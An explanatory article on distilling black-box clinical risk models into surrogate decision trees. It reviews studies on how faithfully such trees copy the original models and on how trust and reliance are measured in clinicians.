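# Clinician trust and distilled surrogates of black-box medical predictors

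## What is a surrogate of a medical predictor, and what is it for?

A surrogate, sometimes called a mimic, is a simple model trained to copy the outputs of a complicated one. In medicine, the complicated model usually estimates a risk, such as the chance that a patient will die in intensive care, and the surrogate is often a decision tree small enough to print on a card. Researchers build surrogates because many strong predictors are black boxes, meaning that a person cannot follow how they turn a patient's data into a risk score, yet clinicians are responsible for how they use that score. Few studies have shown surrogate trees to clinicians, so much of the evidence on whether a readable copy helps them comes from other kinds of explanation, such as heat maps laid over scans, scores for each input, or text written by a language model.

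In an invented case, a 71-year-old man is on a surgical ward three days after a bowel operation. Every hour, a neural network estimates his risk of dying or needing intensive care within a day, using about sixty items from his record. The estimate is now 40 percent, compared with a ward average of about 4 percent. The screen also shows a small decision tree with his path marked: breathing rate above 24, extra oxygen since the morning, and raised lactate (a blood marker of tissues short of oxygen). The doctor on call examined him an hour ago and attributed his fast breathing to pain. She can either call the intensive-care team or override the warning and treat the pain.

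### The network, the tree and the copying

The network in this case computes a risk from its sixty inputs using many thousands of learned weights, few of which correspond to anything a doctor would recognise. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. Each answer leads to another question or to an end point, and all patients who reach the same end point are given the same risk.

Trees are not always readable, though. An ensemble combines the outputs of many trees, often hundreds. In a random forest, the most common kind, each tree learns from a different random sample of the patients and chooses each question from a random subset of the variables. A person could read any one of the trees but not their average, so the forest is as much a black box as the network. A tree's size also affects how readable it is. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating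 trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, point out that a deep tree may be harder to interpret than a compact neural network.

The usual way to make a surrogate is distillation. A teacher model, here the network, learns from past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows. A student model, here the tree, then learns from the teacher's predictions, or from both the predictions and the outcomes. *On the interpretability of machine learning-based model for predicting hypertension* describes training the student on the black box's training data, or similar data, with each outcome replaced by the black box's prediction. A tree trained this way learns which patients the network scores highly, rather than learning directly which patients deteriorated.

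Wongvibulsin, Wu and Zeger (2020), in *Improving Clinical Translation of Machine Learning Approaches Through Clinician-Tailored Visual Displays*, worked through a small real example. They had a registry of 382 heart patients, of whom 75 either died suddenly or had an implanted defibrillator fire for a dangerous rhythm. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the random forest on the patients' data and outcomes.
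2. Collect the forest's predictions for patients it did not train on, by holding some of the data back.
3. Grow a single tree on the same patient variables, with the forest's prediction as the thing to predict.
4. Measure how close the tree's predictions come to the forest's.

The resulting tree had seven questions and eight end points, and it reproduced 88 percent of the variation in the forest's predictions (R-squared 0.88). One question, whether the patient had ever been in hospital for heart failure, accounted for two thirds of the variation by itself. The tree used measurements from heart scans only for patients who had never been in hospital for heart failure.

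That tree is a global surrogate, which copies the predictor for all patients. A local surrogate copies it only for patients similar to the one at hand. To build one for the man on the ward, software would make many slightly altered versions of his record, run each through the network, and fit a simple model to the resulting scores. Markus and colleagues note that a global copy is less exact for any single patient, while local copies can produce very different explanations for two nearly identical patients.

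Clinicians are more likely to encounter SHAP than a surrogate tree. SHAP is a feature attribution method, which gives each input a score for its contribution to one prediction. The scores add up to roughly the model's output, as the review *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* explains. In one scoping review, *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, 21 of the 22 studies that used an explanation method used SHAP.

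### Replacing the network or explaining it

A hospital can replace the network with the tree, or it can keep using the network to make predictions and use the tree only to explain them.

Suppose the tree gives the man on the ward a risk of 25 percent, and the network gives him 40. If the tree has replaced the network, the doctor sees 25 percent and the three answers that produced it. If the tree only explains the network, she sees 40 percent beside the three answers that led the tree to 25. She cannot notice the gap unless the screen shows both numbers.

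The tree's job determines which of its properties matters most. When a readable model makes the prediction itself, its reasons are faithful by design, as Markus and colleagues observe, but it may predict less accurately. The hospital then needs to know how often the tree is right about patients, and how closely it matched the network no longer matters. When the tree explains a network that is still running, the match is almost all that matters, because a poor one attaches one model's reasons to another model's prediction.

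Authors do not always choose a single use for a surrogate. Wongvibulsin and colleagues recommend their tree as an adjunct to the forest, but add that a tree with a high enough R-squared could replace it. The trees in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF*, a study of four heart-failure trials, copy models that estimate how much each patient gains from a drug. These trees are three questions deep and have R-squared values between 0.54 and 0.67, so they miss a third to nearly half of the variation in the original predictions. The study still offers them as rules for use at the bedside. Surrogates can also be useful outside patient care. Che and colleagues built early mimics of intensive-care networks partly to check what the networks had learned against earlier findings.

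### Accuracy, fidelity and alignment with clinical knowledge

Accuracy is how well a model's predictions match what happened to the patients. Papers often summarise it as the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so a network can score well even if every risk it predicts is twice as high as it should be.

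Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how closely a surrogate or explanation matches what the predictor does, whether or not the predictor is right. Alignment with clinical knowledge is how well the reasons given match what the clinician believes about the disease. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration, calls this alignment plausibility and calls for developers to test it separately from fidelity.

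A surrogate's explanation can easily be plausible without matching the network's reasoning. Suppose the network's 40 percent came mostly from how often the nurses had checked the man overnight. Nurses check more often on patients who worry them, so the count predicts trouble. The tree's builders left the count out, so the tree used breathing rate, oxygen and lactate, which tend to be abnormal in the same patients. The doctor then sees three plausible signs of illness, none of which was the main basis for the network's estimate. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, warns that local surrogates of image-reading networks can falsely reassure clinicians in this way, with coherent explanations that don't reproduce the network's logic. The review bases this warning on how such methods work, not on data about how many doctors were misled.

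With the nurses' checks restored as its first question, the tree is faithful, though the doctor may find it odd. If the ward began hourly checks on every patient last week, the number of checks no longer helps predict a patient's risk. The 40 percent is then a mistake, and the tree lets her see it. Lago and colleagues give an imaging example, in which a classifier uses information in the background of the picture to tell sick patients from healthy ones. A heat map that highlights the background scores badly on plausibility but correctly describes the flawed classifier.

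The sudden-death registry raises a similar doubt with real data. In Wongvibulsin and colleagues' table of patients, 19 of the 75 who had the event had been hospitalized for heart failure, compared with none of the other 307. A difference this stark may reflect real risk, or it may reflect how the registry recorded these hospitalizations. The R-squared of 0.88 doesn't show which, because it compares the tree only with the forest, not with the patients. Cardiologists would probably not question the difference, because heart failure is the kind of reason they expect.

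### Trust, reliance and how studies measure them

Trust is what clinicians say they feel about a system, and reliance is whether they act on its advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, stress that either can occur without the other. For example, a customer may distrust a bank adviser but still decide that the advice is the best option available. Similarly, the doctor may think well of the network but override it because she has examined the patient.

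Appropriate reliance means accepting correct predictions and overriding wrong ones. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong prediction, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. These errors are rarely equally harmful. Accepting a false warning wastes half an hour of the intensive-care team's time, but the patient may die if the doctor rejects a true one. The common measures of reliance nonetheless weight both errors equally.

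Most of those measures also come from outside medicine. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Twenty of them used lay people or online crowd workers, on tasks that included judging hotel reviews and naming birds.

Ratings are the simplest measure of trust. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students highlighted images, including chest X-rays, with a fidelity score for each explanation. The participants then rated whether they would recommend the model, from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). These ratings record attitudes to a hypothetical model and did not affect any patient's care.

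An agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the advice. It can overstate reliance because it includes cases in which the clinician would have made the same decision alone. For this reason, Schemmer and colleagues have participants commit to a decision before they see the advice. Suppose a doctor judges 100 patients before seeing the network's verdicts, and her decisions match 80 of them. If she then switches to the network's verdict on 10 of the other 20, her agreement rate is 90 percent. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the switch fraction as how often people change their first answer to adopt the advice. Hers is 10 out of 20, or 50 percent.

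Neither figure measures whether she switched on the right patients. Suppose the network was right on 12 of the 20 disputed cases and she was right on 8. If she switched on 6 of the 12 and 4 of the 8, she followed half of the correct advice and half of the wrong advice, which is no better than tossing a coin. To detect this, Schemmer and colleagues score the two groups separately. One score measures how often people switch to correct advice after a wrong first answer, and the other measures how often they keep a correct first answer despite wrong advice.

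For estimates in percentages, researchers use the weight of advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the clinician moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the doctor on the ward first put the man's risk at 10 percent, saw the network's estimate of 40 percent, and settled on 22 percent. She moved 12 points out of a possible 30, which gives a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it completely. If her first estimate had also been 40 percent, the formula would have divided by zero, so studies drop such cases.

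Bruun, White and colleagues (2022) used the measure in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, in which 283 palliative-care clinicians estimated whether patients with advanced cancer would survive two weeks. Everyone received the same advice, but those who believed it came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.44, compared with 0.31 among those who believed it came from another clinician. The researchers had told the first group that the algorithm was only as accurate as a doctor or nurse. Nobody saw a tree or any other explanation, so the trial gives an idea of how much clinicians change their estimates when they see only a number.

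Overrides are the measure closest to practice, since hospital software can log each warning a clinician dismisses. A raw count mixes good overrides with bad ones, so overrides of right and wrong advice need to be counted separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) did this in an experiment with explanations in ordinary language. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 percent with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

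An experimenter can sort the cases like this because she knows the answers, but it is much harder on a ward. Even if the network's 40 percent is exactly right, six in ten such patients will come to no harm, so one good outcome does not make the warning false. Treatment makes the record even harder to interpret. If the doctor calls the team, and the man gets antibiotics and recovers, the log will have a warning, an acceptance and no deterioration. It would have the same entries if he had only been in pain.

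## How is a deep clinical model turned into trees, and what is lost?

The tree from the sudden-death registry copied a random forest and was trained only on patients in the registry. Anyone with access to a trained model can generate far more training data by making up thousands of patient records and collecting the model's prediction for each. Some methods for turning networks into trees do this, while others use only real patients. The studies of these methods concern actual trees, but they mostly compare models with one another.

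### TREPAN

An ordinary tree-growing program picks the question that best separates the sick from the well, splits the patients by their answers, and repeats this within each branch, so it soon runs short of patients. If it starts with 303, four questions can leave fewer than twenty in a branch, which is too few to choose a fifth question well. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* described TREPAN, a program that avoids this shortage by using the trained network as an oracle, a source that can classify any case. When a branch needs more cases, TREPAN makes up patients whose answers lead to it, and the network labels them. In the experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 cases, real or invented, before choosing each question.

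TREPAN creates artificial patients by drawing each variable separately from its distribution in the training data, so a record can combine values that no real patient would have together. Part of the tree may then describe the network's predictions for patients who could not exist.

TREPAN also has a rule for where to grow next. It expands the end point with the highest value of:

share of patients who reach it × (1 − fidelity there)

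An end point that covers 30 percent of patients and matches the network on 80 percent of them has a value of 0.06. One that covers 5 percent and matches on only half has a value of 0.025, so the program splits it later. Craven and Shavlik capped their trees at 15 questions. With a cap like that, the program may stop before it reaches a small group of unusual patients for whom the tree matches the network poorly.

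One of their datasets was medical, with 13 variables for each of 303 patients investigated for heart disease. The network classified 84.5 percent of held-out patients correctly, compared with 71.0 percent for an ordinary tree trained on the diagnoses and 81.8 percent for TREPAN's tree. TREPAN's tree matched the network's classification for 94.1 percent of patients, so the two disagreed on roughly 18 people. It was also smaller than the ordinary tree, averaging about 12 questions against 17.5. But some of its questions take longer to read because they are short checklists, such as whether a patient has at least two of three findings.

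The basic method now takes only a few lines of code. An example in *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying explanations, fits a tree at most three questions deep to a small network's predicted labels. These labels don't include how confident the network was. With the usual cut-off of 50 percent, patients with predicted probabilities of 51 and 99 percent get the same label, so the tree cannot learn the difference.

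### Copying the scores of an intensive-care network

Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2015), in *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain*, fitted their trees to a network's scores instead of its final classifications. They used the records of 398 children with acute respiratory failure, all on ventilators in intensive care at Children's Hospital Los Angeles. Each record had 27 fixed items, such as the admission diagnosis, and 21 measurements for each of the first four days of ventilation, such as blood gases and ventilator settings. Dropping two values that were always zero left 109 inputs. The main task was to predict which children died within 60 days, as 80 of them did. A second task concerned the number of days a child spent off the ventilator.

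The researchers trained several kinds of network. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the measurements one day at a time and carries information forward from earlier days. A stacked denoising autoencoder first learns to reconstruct records from copies with some values blanked out, and a final layer then turns the learned features into a prediction.

The simpler of the two pipelines goes straight from the network to the trees:

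1. Train the network on the children's records and outcomes.
2. Run the records through the network and keep its soft score for each child, a number between 0 and 1.
3. Fit boosted regression trees to those scores, using the original inputs and making the squared error as small as possible.

The squared error for one child is (network's score − mimic's score)². If the network gives a child 0.70 and the mimic gives 0.60, the error is 0.01. The network's scores contain more detail than the outcomes. Two children who survived both have the outcome 0, but the network may have given one 0.05 and the other 0.45, and the trees can learn from this difference.

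The longer pipeline adds a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, between the network and the trees. The researchers train it to predict the deaths from the values computed by the network's last hidden layer. The boosted trees then copy the logistic regression's scores instead of the network's own. Che and colleagues wanted to know whether the trees would learn better from scores based on the network's internal features than from its final output.

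Boosting builds a model out of many small corrections. Suppose the average score is 0.20 and the network gave one child 0.70. The mimic starts everyone at 0.20, which leaves an error of 0.50 for this child. A small tree is then trained to predict the errors, and the end point she reaches predicts 0.40. The mimic adds only a tenth of that, to avoid fitting noise, so her prediction rises to 0.24, leaving an error of 0.46 for the next tree to reduce. Che and colleagues allowed up to 100 such trees, each three questions deep with at most eight end points.

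They tested every model by cross-validation, dividing the children into five groups and testing on each group after training on the other four. They did this five times, with new random groups each time. Each test group had about 80 children, of whom about 16 had died.

| Model | What it learned to predict | Mortality AUC (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree | Deaths | 0.597 (0.081) |
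| Boosted trees | Deaths | 0.723 (0.065) |
| Autoencoder with logistic regression | Deaths | 0.746 (0.068) |
| LSTM | Deaths | 0.773 (0.062) |
| Single tree | LSTM's scores | 0.712 (0.076) |
| Boosted trees | LSTM's scores | 0.767 (0.059) |
| Single tree | Scores of autoencoder with logistic regression | 0.699 (0.072) |
| Boosted trees | Scores of autoencoder with logistic regression | 0.779 (0.066) |

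### What the mortality figures can support

The best mimic scored 0.779, compared with 0.773 for the best network and 0.723 for boosted trees trained directly on the deaths. Both gaps are smaller than the standard deviations, which run from about 0.06 to 0.08. The 0.779 is also the highest score among six boosted mimics, so it is probably partly luck. Comparing the models group by group might reveal smaller differences, but the paper doesn't do this. The boosted mimics seem to have predicted about as well as the networks, but it is less certain that copying a network produced better boosted trees than learning from the deaths.

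The best mimic was trained to copy the autoencoder with logistic regression, which had an AUC of only 0.746, rather than the best network, the LSTM. The LSTM's own boosted mimic scored 0.767, just below the LSTM. The LSTM used only the daily measurements, while its mimic also used the fixed items, but leaving those items out barely changed the mimic's AUC for mortality.

The boosted trees have a higher AUC than the autoencoder they were trained to imitate, so they can't be an exact copy of it. An exact copy would rank the children in the same order and have the same AUC. The trees' scores must differ from the autoencoder's somewhere, perhaps because small trees smooth over some of the noise in those scores. The improvement is welcome if the trees are meant to replace the autoencoder, but if they are meant to explain it, any departure from its scores is an error, even one that improves the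 predictions.

Matching AUCs wouldn't prove that a copy was faithful, either. For example, the network and its mimic might both score four patients, of whom Ann and Bill died and Carol and Dan survived. The network ranks them Ann, Carol, Bill, Dan from highest risk to lowest, while the mimic ranks them Bill, Dan, Ann, Carol. Of the four possible pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, each model ranks the patient who died higher in three, so both have an AUC of 0.75. But if the ward has time to review only the two patients ranked highest, it would review Ann and Carol using the network and Bill and Dan using the mimic.

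The result tables in Che and colleagues report AUCs but no measure of agreement with the networks. The boosted trees were trained to minimise the squared difference between their predictions and the network's scores, but the paper does not report how large that difference was for children outside the training data. The study therefore found a good predictor of death in these children without establishing how closely it resembled the networks.

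### From a hundred trees to one

The mimics that did well are hard to read. A boosted mimic has 100 trees with up to eight end points each, so it can have 800 end points. To trace one child's score by hand, a doctor would have to answer up to 300 questions and add 100 small corrections.

Che and colleagues print the model's most important tree, which is one of its hundred corrections, and list the inputs that contributed most. For the best mortality mimic, the top four inputs were measures of oxygenation, blood acidity and airway pressure, all reasonable to look at in a child on a ventilator. Their importance scores total about 0.135, on a scale where the scores for all inputs normally add up to 1, so a short list of inputs leaves out most of what the children's model does. Even so, the abstract of a later conference version, *Interpretable Deep Models for ICU Outcome Prediction* (2017),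 says the method can give clinicians interpretable models.

The researchers also tried single trees and acknowledged that the results were poor. A single tree copying the LSTM had an AUC of 0.712, compared with 0.767 for the boosted mimic of the same network. For the autoencoder with logistic regression, the AUC was 0.699 with a single tree and 0.779 with the boosted mimic. These losses are about as large as the standard deviations, so neither would be convincing by itself. But the single tree did worse than the boosted mimic in all twelve comparisons (six teachers on two tasks), by 0.006 to 0.115. The comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same 398 children, but the consistent direction is hard to attribute to chance.

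Che and colleagues let even the single trees grow until everyone in an end point had the same target value. Soft scores differ from child to child, so such a tree could have nearly one end point per child, too many to print on a card. A tree with seven questions might have been less accurate, or it might have been more accurate, since a fully grown tree copies a lot of noise. The study did not include one, so it doesn't show how using a tree small enough for a doctor to read at the bedside would affect accuracy.

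Copying the network did help the single tree, which had an AUC of only 0.597 when trained directly on deaths. Part of the gain may come from the finer scale of the network's soft scores, which would raise the AUC regardless of what the network had learned about respiratory failure. If a tree is grown on deaths until each leaf contains only children who died or only children who survived, every risk it predicts is 0 or 100 percent, and it cannot rank the children within either group.

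Single trees are weak beyond this hospital too. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) conclude that single trees are rarely competitive on complex tasks, where random forests and boosted trees still predict best. They also describe a partial remedy. The usual programs build a tree by choosing one question at a time and never going back, whereas newer ones search for the best whole tree of a given size. Several studies found that this improved accuracy on new cases by a few percentage points. Tree regularization instead changes the network, by penalising it during training if a small tree would copy it badly.

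### Growing a tree for one patient

A tree can also stay small if it approximates the model only for similar patients. Local surrogates do this, on the assumption that a complicated model behaves more simply within such a group. AraucanaXAI, introduced in *Why did AI get this one wrong?* (Parimbelli, Buonocore and colleagues, 2023), uses decision trees as local surrogates and was designed with medicine in mind.

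For the man on the surgical ward, suppose the network issues a warning whenever the risk is above 20 percent. His is 40. The software would then work as follows, using the settings from the example in the package's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms' *araucana-xai* page reproduces:

1. Find the 150 past patients whose records are closest to his.
2. Create 100 artificial patients by blending real ones. If one neighbour has a breathing rate of 22 and a lactate of 1.8, and another has 28 and 3.0, a blend halfway between them has 25 and 2.4.
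3. Run all 250 through the network and record whether it would issue a warning for each, ignoring what actually happened to the real patients.
4. Grow a tree, at most three questions deep, that separates the patients with warnings from those without.
5. Follow the man's own values down the tree and print his path as an if-then rule.

The rule might be to warn if the breathing rate is above 24 and lactate is above 2. For a woman of 30 with asthma, the software would build a new tree from records similar to hers, and that tree might not use lactate. A doctor couldn't combine the two rules to explain how the network works in general.

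The tree also loses the size of the risk. In this example, it learns only whether the network would warn, so a man at 40 percent risk and a man at 90 percent can get the same rule. Parimbelli and colleagues built the method to handle numerical predictions too, so a hospital could instead train the tree to reproduce the network's risk estimate.

A local tree's explanation depends on which past patients count as neighbours. In a hospital with 100,000 past patients, the nearest 150 may be very similar to the patient whose prediction is being explained. In a study of 300, they are half the sample, and the "local" tree is close to a global one. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) argues that the neighbourhood determines what a surrogate's explanation means, because it fixes the region in which the surrogate copies the model. *Defining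 Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) similarly argues that different ways of generating the neighbours lead the surrogate to approximate the black box's decision boundary differently. Two local trees can therefore give different reasons for the same network's prediction about the same patient.

Developers have not settled on one way to choose the neighbours. The *ReasonX* example generates them at random. LORE, the method in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines artificial cases, to produce a balanced set before it grows the tree. Balance matters because a tree has nothing to separate if the network makes the same prediction for every neighbour. But if patients without a warning are hard to find near the man on the ward, the search will bring in people who are not much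 like him.

In the tests so far, AraucanaXAI's trees nearly always matched the model prediction they were explaining. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, found agreement in 48 of 50 cases before showing the trees to ten clinicians in Pavia. In the other two cases, the tree contradicted the model, a boosted-tree ensemble that predicted whether patients with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed.

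Buonocore, Nicora and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of XAI on ALS 6-months mortality prediction*, reported perfect agreement between surrogates and four models on 494 patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. This was an easy test. About 84 percent of the patients died, and the models' balanced accuracy was only 51 to 55 percent. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for those who died and those who survived, so guessing would give 50 percent. A model can get figures like these by predicting death for almost everyone, which any surrogate can copy.

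In the same project, the readable trees also revealed an error in the models' inputs. In an earlier run, the trees consistently split first on whether the record listed the patient as alive. That entry differed from the outcome in only 2 percent of cases, so the models had more or less been given the answer. Buonocore and colleagues had included it by mistake and removed it after seeing it in the trees. They were checking their own model, and no clinician took part in the study.

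### Distilling tabular foundation models

Since 2015, tabular foundation models have appeared as a new kind of teacher. These are large networks that developers train in advance on many tables of data, often artificial ones. A hospital can use one without retraining it by supplying the records and outcomes of past patients along with a new patient's record. The model uses these examples to make a prediction for the new patient. In *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (May 2026), Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues distilled six of these models into simpler ones, using 19 health datasets of roughly 300 to 9,100 patients.

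Their aim was to make models that need little computing power, because many hospital computers have no graphics processors and no connection to outside servers, and foundation models are slow without graphics processors. The main student was LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees. It took about 7 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 187 for the fastest teacher on a graphics processor. The students were not designed to be readable. Each has up to 300 trees, and each tree is six questions deep and can have 64 end points. They are much larger than the mimics from Los Angeles, and a doctor who wanted reasons for their predictions would need another surrogate.

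If a patient is among the examples one of these teachers receives, the model already has that patient's outcome and its score for the patient will be too confident, which is a problem for distillation. Tanna and colleagues therefore split the patients into five groups and had the teacher score each group using only the other four as examples. The sudden-death study took the same precaution with its forest. Che and colleagues describe no such step, so their networks may have scored children whose outcomes they had already learned. The students then learned from the teacher's scores, weighted at 70 percent, and the true outcomes, weighted at 30 percent.

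On the 16 datasets with two possible outcomes, the LightGBM students kept between 98.8 and 99.6 percent of their teachers' AUC. These percentages sound better than they are, because random guessing, with an AUC of 0.5, would keep 57 percent of a teacher's 0.87. The teachers averaged between 0.864 and 0.875 and the students between 0.860 and 0.865. An untuned LightGBM trained without a teacher averaged 0.853, so distillation added about 0.01. Plain logistic regression, which is far easier to read than 300 trees, scored 0.857. Like the tables from Los Angeles, the percentages compare AUCs and do not measure how often student and teacher agree about a patient.

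It's also unclear how much of the small gain came from the teachers' scores. In a test on five of the datasets with small neural networks as students, those trained only on the true outcomes had an average AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.829 for those trained with the full method. Tanna and colleagues left the same test with trees for later work.

The results for calibration are more encouraging, because the distilled LightGBM students kept most of their teachers' calibration. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates, so that about 40 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 40 percent have the outcome. The AUC doesn't measure this, but a ward that calls the intensive-care team when predicted risk exceeds a fixed threshold depends on it. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups patients by predicted risk and averages the gap between the prediction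 and the observed rate. Across 12 datasets, the error was 0.053 to 0.056 for the teachers and 0.058 to 0.063, or about six percentage points, for the LightGBM students. LightGBM without a teacher had an error of 0.090, which fell to 0.069 after a standard correction. The neural-network students did not keep most of their teachers' calibration and had errors above 0.12 before correction.

In eight of the datasets, Tanna and colleagues also measured how far patient groups defined by sensitive attributes differed in the share predicted to have the outcome and in error rates. On average, the LightGBM students had slightly smaller gaps than their teachers, by 0.013 and 0.014 respectively. However, the student of one teacher, TabDPT, had a larger gap in error rates than TabDPT itself, 0.171 against 0.156. A student with a smaller gap than its teacher can also still copy the teacher less well for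 one group than for another, which these measures would not detect. The paper advises hospitals to use their own patients' data to check the student and teacher they plan to use.

On a kidney-disease dataset of 400 patients and three classes, one LightGBM student did far worse than its teacher, with an AUC of 0.749 compared with 0.985. Tanna and colleagues attribute this to their training setup for the student, which does not work for more than two classes. They say distillation with more than two classes should be considered experimental until this is fixed. The headline range of 98.8 to 99.6 percent excludes this result because it covers only the datasets with two classes.

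## How closely do the trees match the original, and what does a fidelity score miss?

Most of the distillation studies report AUCs but not fidelity. Several other medical studies report fidelity scores for surrogate trees, but some of the evidence on what those scores miss comes from feature scores rather than from such trees.

### The usual scores

The simplest score is the share of patients that the tree and the original model put in the same class, such as "warn" or "don't warn". Craven and Shavlik's 94.1 percent for heart disease was one such score. This kind of score ignores how far apart the two models' predicted risks are.

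R-squared uses the risks themselves. Wongvibulsin and colleagues define it as:

R-squared = 1 − (sum of (tree's prediction − model's prediction)²) ÷ (sum of (model's prediction − model's average)²)

Suppose a network gives four patients risks of 5, 10, 15 and 70 percent, an average of 25, and a tree gives them 10, 10, 10 and 70. The squared errors add up to 50 and the squared distances from the average to 2,750, so R-squared is 0.98. Yet the tree gives the same risk to two patients whose risks differ threefold according to the network. The patient at 70 percent accounts for most of the variation, so a tree that matches the network on that patient can score well without distinguishing among the other three.

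The usual score for a local tree is how often it agrees with the network on records similar to the patient's. If the software builds a tree from 250 records similar to those of the man on the surgical ward, and the tree matches the network on 235 of them, the score is 94 percent. The tree could still disagree with the network about him, so it's worth checking that separately. The 48 matches out of 50 in the Pavia study came from this kind of separate check.

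Any of these scores can be too high if researchers calculate it on the same patients they used to grow the tree. Wongvibulsin and colleagues point out that a large enough tree can reach an R-squared arbitrarily close to 1. Such a tree may have memorised the model's predictions for those patients and may do worse on new patients.

### Why 93 percent agreement can be poor

In an invented example, a hospital runs a network and its surrogate tree on 1,000 patients. The network flags 100 of them and the tree flags 60, with 45 in common.

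| | Tree flags | Tree does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network flags | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Network does not flag | 15 | 885 | 900 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The tree and the network agree on 45 + 885 = 930 patients, or 93 percent. But the tree reproduces only 45 of the network's 100 alarms. If the hospital uses the tree to explain the network, for the other 55 alarms the doctor will see a warning beside a path that ends in "low risk".

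A tree that flagged nobody would agree with the network on 900 patients, so it would score 90 percent without asking a single question. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the tree flagged its 60 patients at random, both models would flag 0.10 × 0.06 of the patients and neither would flag 0.90 × 0.94, for a chance agreement of 0.852. Kappa is then (0.93 − 0.852) ÷ (1 − 0.852), or about 0.53. It is 0 for the tree that flags nobody and 1 for a perfect copy.

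Kappa still combines both kinds of disagreement in one number. For a warning system, it is more informative to report the share of the network's alarms that the tree reproduces (45 percent here) and the share of the tree's alarms that the network also raises (75 percent).

### Training a network that a small tree can copy

The methods described so far fit a tree to a finished network. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) introduced tree regularization, which instead trains the network to be easier for a small tree to copy. This is possible because networks with similar accuracy can differ greatly in complexity.

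Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to make its prediction error small. Tree regularization adds a penalty:

total = prediction error + λ × average number of questions

To count the questions, the researchers grow a tree that copies the network at that point in training, then average the number of questions it asks per training patient. They multiply this average by λ, the weight they choose to give simplicity, and add it to the network's error. Suppose one version of the network has an error of 100 and its tree asks an average of 20 questions, while another has an error of 104 and its tree asks 6. With λ at 1, the totals are 120 and 110, so the simpler version is preferred because it has the lower total. With λ at 0.1, they are 102 and 104.6, so the more accurate version is preferred.

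Training finds which small change to each weight would lower the total, but such a change usually leaves the tree as it was and occasionally alters it abruptly. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network to estimate the number of questions from the main network's weights. The estimate changes smoothly, so the usual training methods can use it.

They tested the method on records from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and 53,236 patients with HIV, using a recurrent network that processes each record in time order. For sepsis, when the copying tree used an average of 2 to 10 splits per prediction, the networks trained this way had AUCs 0.05 to 0.1 higher than networks simplified with standard penalties. Trees trained directly on the outcomes were noticeably less accurate.

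The penalty measures how many questions the tree uses, not how often it disagrees with the network, so a small tree may still match the network poorly. Wu and colleagues measured the match separately, as the share of test examples on which the tree and the network made the same prediction.

| Outcome predicted | Agreement between tree and network |
|---|---|
| Sepsis: death in hospital | 0.81 |
| Sepsis: death within 90 days | 0.88 |
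| Sepsis: mechanical ventilation | 0.90 |
| Sepsis: drugs to raise blood pressure (median) | 0.92 |
| Sepsis: drugs to raise blood pressure (maximum) | 0.93 |
| HIV: CD4 immune-cell count below 200 | 0.84 |
| HIV: success of therapy | 0.88 |
| HIV: poor adherence to treatment | 0.90 |
| HIV: death | 0.93 |
| HIV: onset of AIDS | 0.93 |

The paper concludes that the tree's paths will be trustworthy in most cases. But the table doesn't show how often the network predicted each outcome, so a reader can't tell how far 0.93 is above the score of a tree that always answers no. If the network predicted death for 7 percent of the HIV examples, that tree would also score 0.93.

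The evidence on trust came from one doctor, a sepsis specialist. He told the researchers that the trees helped him understand what the networks might be doing, and so decide whether to trust them. The ventilation tree seemed sensible to him because it used oxygen, carbon dioxide and breathing rate, which all relate to how well a patient is breathing. The tree for death in hospital puzzled him because it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data.

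That puzzling tree has the lowest agreement of the ten, differing from its network on nearly one prediction in five. Its odd branches may therefore be the tree's own mistakes rather than anything the network had learned. Checking this would require running those young patients through the network itself. The specialist also only commented on the trees and did not use them to make decisions about patients.

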